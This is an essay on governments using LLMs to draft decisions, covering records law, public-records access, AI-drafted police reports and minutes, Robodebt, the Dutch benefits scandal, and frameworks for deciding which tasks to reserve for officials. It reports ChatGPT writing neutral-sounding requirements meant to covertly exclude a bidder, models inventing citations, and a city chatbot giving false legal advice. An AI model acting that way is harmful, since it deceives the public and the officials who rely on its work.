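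In 2025 an employee of the city of Bellingham, Washington, used ChatGPT to draft the requirements for new billing software. According to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026), the employee preferred VertexOne and asked for a requirement that would exclude its rival, Origin SmartCity, "without explicitly saying so." ChatGPT wrote neutral-sounding sentences barring software that relied on a third party's platform, and they went word for word into a list of 350 requirements. VertexOne won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million, and Origin SmartCity came second with a bid about $1 million lower.

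The employee may honestly have thought VertexOne was best, since the chats show no financial tie to it, and KNKX could not establish whether the wording affected the result. The city opened an independent investigation after reporters asked about the chats. But anyone reading only the bid documents would have seen a routine technical requirement. ChatGPT did what the employee asked and made no factual error that a checker could have caught.

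### What federal agencies may delete

In August 2026, the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which regulates how long US agencies keep their records, addressed prompts and drafts in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Information becomes a record if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and preserves it, or ought to preserve it, for its value as evidence or information. Whether an AI chat qualifies depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether it relies on the chat for a decision, circulates it or saves it in an agency system.

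| AI material | Likely a federal record? |
|---|---|
| A prompt saved in an agency system and used for official purposes | Yes |
| An output saved in an agency system and used for official business | Yes |
| Research answers that nobody uses | No |
| A chat log an employee keeps only to refresh her memory | No |
| A chat log the agency captures to investigate an employee | Yes |
| A meeting summary that staff circulate or adopt as the official one | Yes |
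| Meeting notes for one person's own recollection | No |

An agency can delete an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. If a federal employee asks an LLM for a draft refusal, edits it and signs it, the agency must keep the letter for as long as the rules for such letters require, but it may be able to delete the prompt and the draft the same day. If the chat stayed on ChatGPT's servers and nobody saved it in an agency system, there may be no record to delete, because in NARA's view an agency does not necessarily "receive" what a company's platform passively stores.

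The exception for material kept for "personal convenience" comes from the rules on paper records, which let an employee throw away rough notes that she had never shown anyone or relied on for a decision. It makes sense for idle questions, because agencies would otherwise have to manage a lot of trivia. But the old rules could depend on whether a document had been shared because staff needed one another's help to write anything. A manager who emailed a colleague to ask for a refusal letter had shared her instructions, and the email was probably a record. If she types the same instructions to an LLM, they look more like a private note. As drafting moves from colleagues to LLMs, much of the old paper trail could disappear without anyone deciding to drop it.

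An agency could keep everything important under this guidance if it wanted to. NARA also requires agencies' policies to document all substantive decisions, allow scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of people affected. Its example is an agency that preserves the prompts it used to search for documents, in case it has to explain the search in court. But each agency decides for itself what counts as a record, and agencies with something to hide will find the exceptions easy to use. The covering note, NARA's *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026), adds that the guidance sets no policy on e-discovery, the exchange of electronic evidence in lawsuits.

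The main objection, in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026), is that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Marcum (2026) complained that the public apparently had no chance to comment on the policy. The policy affects many people, since the government's discount deals with AI companies had more than 3.4 million users in May, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

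Indiana's state archive has a simpler rule. Under the Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management*, any interaction with AI in the course of someone's job is a public record, whether or not anyone saved it in a government system. This includes interactions on personal accounts, which state policy forbids staff to use for work. The rule closes the gap in the federal guidance in principle, but the archive can't know what an employee typed on her own phone. Prompts and outputs also fall under the retention rules in North Carolina, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*.

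### Who gets to read the chats

An agency can keep its AI chat logs and still refuse to release them. The US housing department did this when the legal group Democracy Forward asked how DOGE's team there had used AI to pick regulations to change or repeal. Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that the department withheld more than 100 documents. The department claimed that AI prompts fell under the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies withhold frank internal discussions that precede a decision. Colorado Springs gave a similar reason for refusing to release its mayor's chats to a television station.

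Other public bodies have been more open. The Texas transportation department released many employees' conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). In Britain, a journalist used the freedom of information law to get the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology minister. johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts* attributes the release to Kyle's use of a government device and asks whether officials' Google searches should also be released. As of September 2026, no American court had published a ruling on whether the public can see officials' AI chats.

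The deliberative process privilege exists because staff would give less candid advice if it might become public. An LLM has no career at risk, so its responses have a weak claim to protection. The employee's prompts have a stronger claim, because someone who tests a bad idea on a chatbot and drops it has done nothing wrong, and agencies should want employees to keep doing this. The claim to protection gets much weaker once the agency uses the result. Under existing law, an agency can lose the privilege for an internal memo by adopting it as its own position, and courts could reasonably treat an AI draft that an agency copied into its decision the same way.

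Lawsuits over a decision don't necessarily reveal how AI was used in it. The D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that deliberative documents are normally not part of the administrative record, so a challenger may need other evidence of bad faith to get the chats that would prove it. The plaintiffs in the humanities grants case did get the ChatGPT answers, but they already knew that outsiders had run the process.

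A reporter for Transformer sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some refused and a handful sent screenshots. The fullest release so far came from Lee Spell, the Kingsland city manager, who sent all 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions. He had asked ChatGPT to adapt DeKalb County's proposed data center rules, and the sessions showed that it wrote and edited most of the resulting ordinance. The council passed it 3–0 after one member praised whoever had put it together. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the city had not held a public hearing that state law required. When residents complained, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword his reply "without sound like we broke the law." The finished email alone would not have shown residents that he was worried about sounding that way.

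Other city managers will have noticed that Spell drew national ridicule for doing what open-records advocates ask of officials, while the governments that refused avoided it.

### References to studies that don't exist

Most of the publicly known failures are invented references. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report on the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations, which Deloitte had prepared for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October, the department posted a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model and kept the same recommendations. Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee.

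The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two such documents within months. Its ten-year education plan, released in August 2025, cited at least 15 sources that journalists could not find. One was a film that seems to exist only as an example in a university's citation guide. In November, journalists found at least four false citations in a health staffing plan that the province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million to write. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, would correct them, and stood by its recommendations.

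Software can catch these errors by looking up every reference, and newer models make fewer of them. Deloitte's correction is more worrying. Rudge noticed that the corrected Australian report sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. A government agency that defended a decision this way in an American court would have a problem under *Chenery*, because nobody relied on the replacement references, however good they may be, when writing the recommendation.

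A list of references is poor evidence of research. A file should identify the documents that someone opened before deciding, which is usually a much shorter list.

### Police reports and minutes

A police report is supposed to contain what an officer saw and did, so it matters more than usual who chose the words. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to edit. Some mistakes made by such tools are harmless, as when one in Heber City, Utah, produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. An officer will catch that mistake, but might not notice if a draft includes "he refused to step back" when the man had only hesitated.

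If the case comes to trial, a defense lawyer will want to know whether the officer wrote that sentence or left it in from the AI's draft. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One kept no copy of its first draft, and that an Axon manager had said this was deliberate, to spare police and prosecutors trouble over disclosure. An officer whose testimony differed from her report could then have blamed the software, and without the first draft nobody could have checked whether she was right.

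In October 2025, California passed a law on police reports written partly or wholly with AI, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Each report must state that AI was used and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and what footage it drew on. Under NARA's guidance, a federal agency might be free to delete the same kind of draft as an intermediary record.

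Keeping the draft doesn't help much if the officer gave the AI almost no information. In November 2025, a federal judge in Chicago, Sara Ellis, described body camera footage of an immigration agent who gave ChatGPT a short sentence about an encounter and several images, then asked it to write the narrative for a use-of-force report. She thought this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the footage. Any details in the report beyond that sentence could not have come from the agent's memory, because he gave ChatGPT nothing else except the images.

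Minutes often become the official reasons for a council's or board's decision. In an invented example, a council votes 3–2 to refuse a bar's outdoor terrace. One member of the majority complains about noise, another about parking, and the third says nothing. An LLM that summarizes the recording may write that the council refused the terrace "because of concerns about noise and parking." No member gave both reasons, and no majority gave either one, even though the summary sounds fair. If the bar appeals, that sentence will look like the council's reasoning.

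The problem lies in the summarizing, so better transcription won't fix it. The clerk could limit the AI's minutes to the motion, the vote and who said what, and ask the council to adopt the reasons for its decision separately. Council members also usually approve the minutes at their next meeting and can object to a sentence they don't recognize, which is a check most offices lack. The clerk should keep the recording at least until then, so that a member who remembers the meeting differently can check the minutes against it.

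### A file for one refusal

A defensible file for the homeowner's garage could be short. In this version, the planner refuses because a flood moved the creek's bank after the city allowed three other garages nearby.

| Item | What the file contains | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sources checked | The lot survey, the new flood map, the three earlier permits and the neighbor's letter, with the date the planner opened each | Whether she had the evidence when she decided |
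| Prompt | Her full instructions, the files she supplied, the model's name and version, and the time | Whether she asked for an assessment or for arguments to refuse |
| AI draft | The first version, unedited | What the LLM contributed |
| Changes | A comparison of the draft with the letter she sent | Whether she changed the substance or only the commas |
| Her own reason | Two or three sentences, written before she opened the draft | Whether the letter's reasons were hers |
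| Name | Her name, her authority to decide and the date | Who can answer questions |

The city has to keep the draft as well as the prompt, because an LLM may answer the same prompt differently next time, and the company may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks. The city can't keep the model's training data, which some open-government advocates would also like to see, because it never had that data.

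The planner's own reason might read: "The flood moved the bank 12 feet toward the house. The garages we allowed went up before that. I'd approve a smaller one." This is blunter than an LLM's version would be, and more useful to the homeowner because it tells her she could get a permit for a smaller garage. The planner could cheat by having an LLM write this note too, and the file couldn't prove that she wrote it herself. But using an LLM for three sentences would save almost no time, and she would have to defend them if anyone questioned her.

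Storing these records costs almost nothing because they are mostly text. The planner's time is a larger expense. If she spends 10 minutes on the note and list of sources for each refusal, 200 refusals a year would take about 33 hours. The largest expense may be answering requests to see the chats, because an employee has to read them first and remove confidential material. At three minutes a session, reviewing Spell's 1,974 sessions would take about 99 hours. Keeping decision files separate from everyday chats would avoid much of that work and protect the privacy of employees whose chats include personal requests, such as help declining a birthday party invitation.

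A more serious worry is that staff who know the city keeps everything will use AI where the city can't see. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, describes thousands of pages of logs that included no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used ChatGPT and Claude, but said her chats weren't saved because she hadn't logged in. She considered the work "transitory." None of the documents Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although state guidance called for labels and Everett, another of the cities, had told its staff to add them. Rules that depend on staff to disclose their AI use evidently don't work very well.

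Lund's case is also somewhat encouraging, because she said she now makes sure she is logged in. Fear of disclosure can lead people to avoid leaving records, but a public records request can also prompt them to start keeping them. Agencies can encourage record-keeping by providing an approved tool that saves decision-related chats automatically and works as well as the one on an employee's phone. They should also be careful about using the logs to discipline people. In one of NARA's two worked examples, an agency captures a worker's chats in order to investigate her, which is unlikely to encourage candor.

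*Overton Park* suggests another incentive to keep the prompt and the draft. If the city used AI on the refusal and can't produce them, an appeals board could let the homeowner question the planner in person, as judges may when an agency left no findings. A planner who had kept the file would normally avoid this, and one who wrote the letter without AI could say so and hand over her notes. Most planners would probably rather spend the 10 minutes keeping the file than be questioned.

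## Do human officials do these tasks better, and is reserving them worth the cost?

Good records also show how much an outcome depends on who decides it. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared American immigration judges who handled similar asylum cases. Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. If the two judges received a similar mix of cases, at least 83 of every 100 applicants would have got a different decision from the other judge. Nationally, female judges granted about 54% of applications and male judges about 37%.

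The Government Accountability Office found a similar spread among the judges who hear Social Security disability appeals. It estimated in 2017 that the share of claims allowed could differ by as much as 46 percentage points from one judge to another, after adjusting for differences between claimants. That range had narrowed by only about 5 points since 2007.

Delay does harm too. GAO counted about 110,000 people who died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal, though many were gravely ill and would have died even with a faster decision. American immigration courts had more than 3.5 million cases pending in late 2024.

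When officials must handle each case personally, other people wait longer. Under Nevada's plan for five-minute unemployment rulings, a referee could in theory decide 36 cases in the three hours that one takes now. If the drafts were as good as the referees' own rulings, it would be hard to justify the old method to the other 35 people. However, according to Pasquale, the state's employment department will investigate when a referee disagrees with the tool. These investigations might improve the tool, but they are also worrying because they give busy referees a reason to agree with it.

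### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) is the best-known critique of requiring human decisions. It examines four principles that could justify rights like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR and rejects them all.

| Possible justification | Huq's reply |
|---|---|
| People decide more accurately | Where either could do the task, machine-learning tools often make fewer mistakes |
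| Individuals should be able to take part and give reasons | People often take part only through lawyers, and a rushed official can be as baffling and humiliating as a computer |
| Machines don't reason about the individual | Governments already act on generalizations, as with vaccine mandates |
| Automation concentrates power and encourages overreliance | Audits and direct limits on power would work better than a right that scattered individuals must claim |

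Huq cites Flint, Michigan, as an example of the harm that preferring human decision-makers can cause. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a machine-learning tool that predicted which homes had dangerous water pipes. The city then chose where to dig on its own and found far fewer dangerous pipes.

His argument weakens the case for reserved functions less than his conclusion suggests. He was arguing against a right that an individual could invoke, whereas a reserved function is a duty the agency must perform whether or not Millbank asks. He also concedes that human decisions can have useful side effects, such as leaving room for the law to develop. He limits his case to frequent decisions with plenty of past data to learn from, which excludes most drainage reports. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, at least "until it is possible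 to settle morals by machine."

That exception is harder to interpret now than in 2020. Huq derived it from the technical limits of prediction tools, but an LLM can discuss the ethics of a discount rate more fluently than most finance directors. If the exception was about ability, it may be losing its basis, but better models don't affect it if it was about who has the authority to settle such questions.

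Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the existing right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and wants the law to protect people's agency by other means. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to treating flawed officials as a reason to automate, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a fair objection to replacing a good judge, but it is weaker in a case like that of the Colombian assigned to the 5% judge.

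### Could AI make government easier to check?

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) makes a more ambitious case for AI. Governments need experts for complex problems, but judges, legislators and the public struggle to check what experts do. Since the 1880s, American law has addressed this by requiring more records, reasons and procedure, which have themselves become hard to follow. When the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on fine particles in the air, changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble.

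Caputo thinks AI can help with both problems because it makes decisions easier to understand as well as easier to produce. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions a rule's cost estimate depends on and how changing them would affect it. Asking that about the drainage report would have revealed the difference between 3% and 7% in seconds. Instead of a form letter, a losing applicant could get an explanation of what her evidence failed to show.

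He divides official decisions into three types.

| Type of decision | Examples | What AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Many cases, little discretion | Benefits, licenses, permits | Help process applications, flag unusual ones, explain results |
| Technical rules | Air-quality standards, drug approvals | Summarize evidence and model effects, so that others can check the experts |
| Tradeoffs between values | Emissions against production, privacy against security | Set out the choices and leave the decision to people |

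About the last type, he warns that AI could be used for "values laundering," or hiding a moral or political choice behind technology that appears neutral. An official who wanted to favor business over clean air could adopt a system that did so, then present its output as analysis.

But the types aren't as separate as the table suggests. Caputo is least worried about AI in the first type and puts disability claims there, yet judges' decisions on those claims differ by up to 46 points. Some judges may be misapplying a clear rule, in which case AI could remove much of the variation. Or the rule may leave judges to decide how much pain is too much to work through. A single AI system would then make that value judgment for every claimant in the country, and it would look like routine processing.

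His safeguards mostly apply to the AI system as a whole rather than to individual cases. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system and give notice when an update materially changed its results. Courts would defer more to an agency if independent auditors had verified its system. He also suggests tracking how often reviewers override the AI. He admits that his plan fails if auditing costs rise as fast as the systems' complexity, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

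Caputo's best argument for centralizing is that correcting one AI model fixes every later case, whereas correcting one biased judge on appeal barely changes the system. But a mistake in a central system also affects everyone, and the correction helps only if the agency makes it.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Australia's welfare agency ran such a system, now called Robodebt. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

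People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. Robodebt's error was to divide the yearly figure by 26 and compare the average with what people had reported. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the next 13 fortnights. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. She then has to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

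The average would have been the same whichever fortnights she had worked, whereas a caseworker who phoned her old employer would have had evidence about the weeks in question. Huq generally accepts statistical evidence for predictions but concedes that it may be unsuitable for blaming someone for a past act.

LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by late 2016 the Australian government was sending more than 20,000 Robodebt notices a week. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government had hoped to save money, but after refunds and other expenses the scheme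 cost it a net A$565 million, according to a Commission figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

Tribunal members caught the error and repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. In Caputo's terms, a single correction to the formula would have fixed every later case, yet the officials in charge didn't correct it.

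The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is weaker evidence against automation. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay their benefits, sometimes over tiny mistakes. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The Associated Press reported that a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation. The government resigned the month after the inquiry's findings.

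Software played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but human judgment was available at nearly every stage and did little good. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications for risk and treated non-Dutch nationality as a warning sign. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, without learning why the model had flagged them. They also thought the law required them to reclaim the whole benefit over a small error, and for years the courts agreed. A second inquiry, by the Dutch House of Representatives (2024), concluded that all three branches of government had been "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens."

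The effort to compensate victims also went badly. The finance ministry has compensated 44,000 people, but at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to sources cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Officials had warned about these mistaken payments, which would total at least €600 million at €30,000 or more each.

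### How much of this applies to LLM drafts?

Neither government used an LLM. Robodebt ran on fixed rules, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission criticized its inability to act outside them. A current LLM could read the woman's letter about losing her job and, if asked to check, would probably notice that the average was misleading. So rigidity is a poor argument against LLM drafts.

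LLMs have a different weakness. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) notes that systems that learn from data behave less predictably than hand-written rules. Robodebt's formula was simple enough that a lawyer could write it down and show a court why it was wrong. If an LLM wrongly flagged some claimants and not others, a lawyer might need thousands of letters to find the pattern.

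The way these schemes were run is their most clearly relevant feature for LLMs. A few people chose a harsh policy, software applied it faster than anyone could object, and the burden of proof fell on people with little money or time. A similar scheme could use an LLM to write more polite notices. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the agency had calculated the debt, whereas an LLM could write every recipient a clear personal explanation. An explanation that showed the averaging would help recipients challenge a wrong debt, but they might pay it if the explanation only sounded reasonable.

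Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, says people misjudged what the machine could do, rather than the machine itself failing. She is right about Robodebt, but similar people will decide what to delegate to LLMs and may misjudge them too. Australia has since promised to put humans back at the center of its services. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes.

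### Discretion moves to whoever designs the system

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) explained why automation doesn't remove human choice by tracing how the Netherlands awarded student grants. Until the 1960s, officials knew many of the students and had enormous freedom. They gave women smaller grants because women could supposedly sew their own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education.

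Computers gradually took over the assessment of students' applications. By the early 1980s, officials still formally assessed each one, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that the computer could decide alone, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. Similarly, a prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if a road sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this after fines were automated.

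Automation helped students in one way, since seeing a student arrive by car could no longer influence the decision. But someone still had to turn vague legal terms into exact definitions, and that power passed from caseworkers to system designers and the lawyers who advised them. The designers' reading of the rules on travel expenses, for example, applied to every student until a court rejected it. A student treated unfairly by a caseworker could at least see who had made the decision, which was harder when the decision followed from a designer's definition.

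The shift has gone much further since. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of 11 million yearly tax returns. The rules had built up over so many years that even IT experts couldn't separate them from the rest of the software. One agency's result feeds into the next agency's decision, so an incorrect income figure can reduce several benefits at once. Ministers and senior managers still have to approve changes, so they remain formally in charge of choices they may not understand.

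When LLMs draft decisions, some of this power goes to whoever writes their standing instructions. If a benefits office tells its LLM to "be cautious where evidence is incomplete," that phrase could make more people lose their benefits than any caseworker could. The AI company also has some of this power, because its training affects how the model interprets "cautious," and an update could change that overnight. An LLM may also treat a missing payslip in a way that nobody chose, whereas in the Dutch systems a designer had at least chosen each definition.

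### Arguments that weaken as AI improves

Seven arguments for keeping work with officials come up repeatedly, and better AI affects them differently.

| Argument for a human official | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|
| Officials are more accurate | Weakens it wherever there is a right answer |
| AI invents facts and sources | Weakens it |
| AI is biased | Weakens it, but leaves a choice about who bears the remaining errors |
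| The law gives the power to an official | None, though legislators can change the law |
| Someone must answer for the decision | None |
| The public must consent to value choices | None |
| Staff will lose their expertise | Weakens it partly |

The argument that officials are more accurate is already weak for some tasks, because caseworkers often rejected correct suggestions and AI now closely matches professional forecasters. AI should also invent references less often, so an agency that bases its rule on either accuracy or invented references may have no reason left for it in two years.

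Bias is more complicated. Suppose a tool looks for incorrect benefit claims in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 100 | 50 |
| Claims the tool flags | 100 | 50 |
| Flags that are right | 80 | 40 |
| People with correct claims whom it flags anyway | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 10 of 950 (1.1%) |

In each group, the tool catches 80% of incorrect claims and 80% of its flags are right. Yet people in Group A who did nothing wrong are twice as likely to face an investigation. Huq points out that the usual measures of false alarms can't all be equal across groups. Until a tool makes no errors, somebody has to decide which inequality to accept. Human investigators create the same problem, but usually nobody calculates it.

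### Do the other arguments hold up?

Legal authority is decisive today, but it is little help in deciding what the law should be, since a legislature can change the statute, as Germany's did for some tax assessments. The law may also protect reserved functions less than their defenders hope. Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* summarizes the legal scholar Adam Crews's prediction that today's judges will respond to new limits on agencies' AI by asking, "But where does the statute say that?"

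The argument for preserving staff expertise depends partly on how accurate the AI is. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, by the law professor Michael Karanicolas, warns that agencies which replace experienced staff with AI will find it harder to notice when the AI fails. This matters less if the AI seldom fails. An agency could also keep its staff in practice without making real applicants wait, by having them decide a sample of old cases without help, much as pilots train in simulators. It would still need some people who understood the subject well enough to change the policy, but far fewer than it needs to process every application.

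Answerability is a stronger argument for human officials, though people often claim too much for it. Robodebt ran for four years even though its officials could lose their jobs, be made to testify about their motives or feel ashamed, and the Dutch prime minister who resigned over the benefits scandal was soon leading another government. A claimant may get more from a right to challenge the decision, as Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose in *The Right to Contest AI*, than from an official's name on the letter. She needs someone with the power to change the result, even if that person didn't write the first version. So answerability justifies having a named official with real power over the decision, but it doesn't show that the official must do every case from the beginning.

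The last and best of the four reasons is consent to value choices. People who lose out from a choice between flood protection and lower taxes can accept it more easily if someone they helped elect made it or appointed the person who did. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. If it does, voters could consent to much more automation, but their consent would still be needed.

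The argument's weak point is that most officials' choices already have very little public consent behind them. Nobody in the homeowner's city voted on how much light a neighbor's kitchen should get, and the file may have gone to a planner who happens to care about light. A council that debated the question, adopted a written standard and had an LLM apply it could claim more public consent than the planner can. The argument therefore supports keeping the choice with people who have authority from the public, which may mean making it once, publicly, for everyone. It doesn't support leaving the choice to the planner's personal taste, or to the model when the council's standard doesn't cover something, such as creeks.

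## How can an agency decide which parts of a task to reserve?

An agency that wants officials to keep making the real choices must first find those choices, which are scattered through its paperwork. Several recent proposals offer ways to sort the work, and the easiest way to compare them is to apply each one to the same letter.

In a hypothetical example, a city has $3 million for flood-protection grants, which give each homeowner a flat $10,000 for pumps, valves and barriers. A house qualifies if it is in the mapped flood area or has flooded before. An LLM has read one homeowner's 12-page application and drafted a refusal. According to the draft, her house is outside the mapped area and nothing in her file shows earlier flooding.

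### Four tests on one refusal

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use an LLM's output when the effort of verifying it "is comparable to or exceeds" the effort of doing the analysis themselves. A lawyer can check an LLM's claim that a rule fits the holding of one case, but would struggle to check that it fits every relevant precedent.

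The refusal contains a claim of each kind. Looking up the house on the flood map takes two minutes. To confirm that nothing in the file shows earlier flooding, a caseworker has to read the whole file, which takes 30 of the 40 minutes needed for a full assessment. Under Ascher's test, the city could rely on the LLM to check the map but not to establish that the file contains no evidence of earlier flooding.

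Ascher also wants reviewers' capacity to limit how much an agency produces. If reviewers have $H$ hours a week and each draft needs $t$ hours of checking, the number of drafts should satisfy

$$N \le \frac{H}{t}.$$

He bases the test on the mistakes LLMs tend to make and deliberately leaves out democratic accountability. The test should therefore loosen as LLMs improve, because a city could then reasonably check only some of the claims about missing evidence and trust the rest.

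Canada's federal government scores the whole system rather than each part of a task. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete a questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets the score for each level.

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score | Human role |
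|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | The system may decide alone |
| III | High | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision |

The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same requirement for a human decision at the two highest levels.

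The scoring can let a department drop the human decision-maker because it has safeguards such as an audit trail, which is a poor reason even if the safeguards are good. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. Suppose a tool that drafts refusals scores 95, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. Another 41 questions cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and appeals. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for these, it takes 15% off its risk score. The 95 points become about 81, or 48%, and the tool drops to Level II, where the department could use it to refuse the homeowner without anyone reading her file.

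One question about the type of decision is worth at most 8 points, while the questions about data are worth up to 55. Departments that don't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option, so a department that knows less about its own system can get a lower risk score.

The directive covers some drafting tools. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists as covered systems that recommend approval or denial, or that summarize a client's information for the officer who decides on eligibility. It excludes "drafting documents" when this doesn't affect anyone's rights. The government's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* also excludes routine correspondence. An LLM that reads the homeowner's file and proposes a refusal is therefore covered, but one that tidies up a refusal the caseworker has already decided on probably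 isn't.

This boundary is better than most because it depends on whether the draft could influence the decision, not on who signs. It also covers pilots that affect real applicants. However, the directive doesn't cover budgets and program rules, because they aren't decisions about a particular client. Outsiders also can't easily see how the human role works in practice. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, studied all 409 systems on Canada's federal AI register and found that the register obscures the discretion and training needed to run them.

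Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, set conditions for using LLMs in policymaking. The letters stand for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency:

- **Control:** people decide what the LLM is for and stay able to do the work without it.
- **Rigour:** they treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources.
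- **Accountability:** a specific person answers for each decision it contributed to.
- **Fairness:** they look for groups and views that it has underrepresented, and draw on other sources to fill the gaps.
- **Transparency:** they disclose how they used it, more fully as its role moves "from expression to substance."

For the refusal, a named caseworker would check the map and the file, and the letter would disclose that an LLM had drafted the reasons. But the principles don't settle whether the LLM should have proposed a refusal at all, and a named person can approve a draft without scrutinizing it. Fourie and colleagues disclose that an LLM first drafted their table of principles, and they say that they verified the facts and take responsibility. That is more candid than most government documents, though readers still can't tell how much of the table the LLM contributed.

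*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems instead of tasks. It distinguishes one kind of system from another only where the technical difference matters for public values, such as a citizen's ability to contest a decision.

| Type of system | How it works | What this means for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Suits the map check, since an auditor can read the rule |
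| Glass-box | Learns rules that experts can inspect | Could estimate flood risk from past floods |
| Black-box | Learns rules that even experts can't meaningfully inspect | Might estimate it better, but the homeowner would struggle to contest the result |
| General-purpose | An outside company usually trains it for many uses | Can write reasons, which may not reflect how it reached its answer |
| Agentic | Acts over time toward a goal | Could ask her for receipts and close her file if she didn't reply |

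The typology is most useful for choosing how to supervise. If an agentic system sent the request for receipts to an old address, reviewing only the final letter would catch the error too late. The city should also test an LLM on the city's own files before using it, because a company's general test scores are weak evidence of how well it will handle flood grants. New York City's chatbot for business owners wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of workers' tips.

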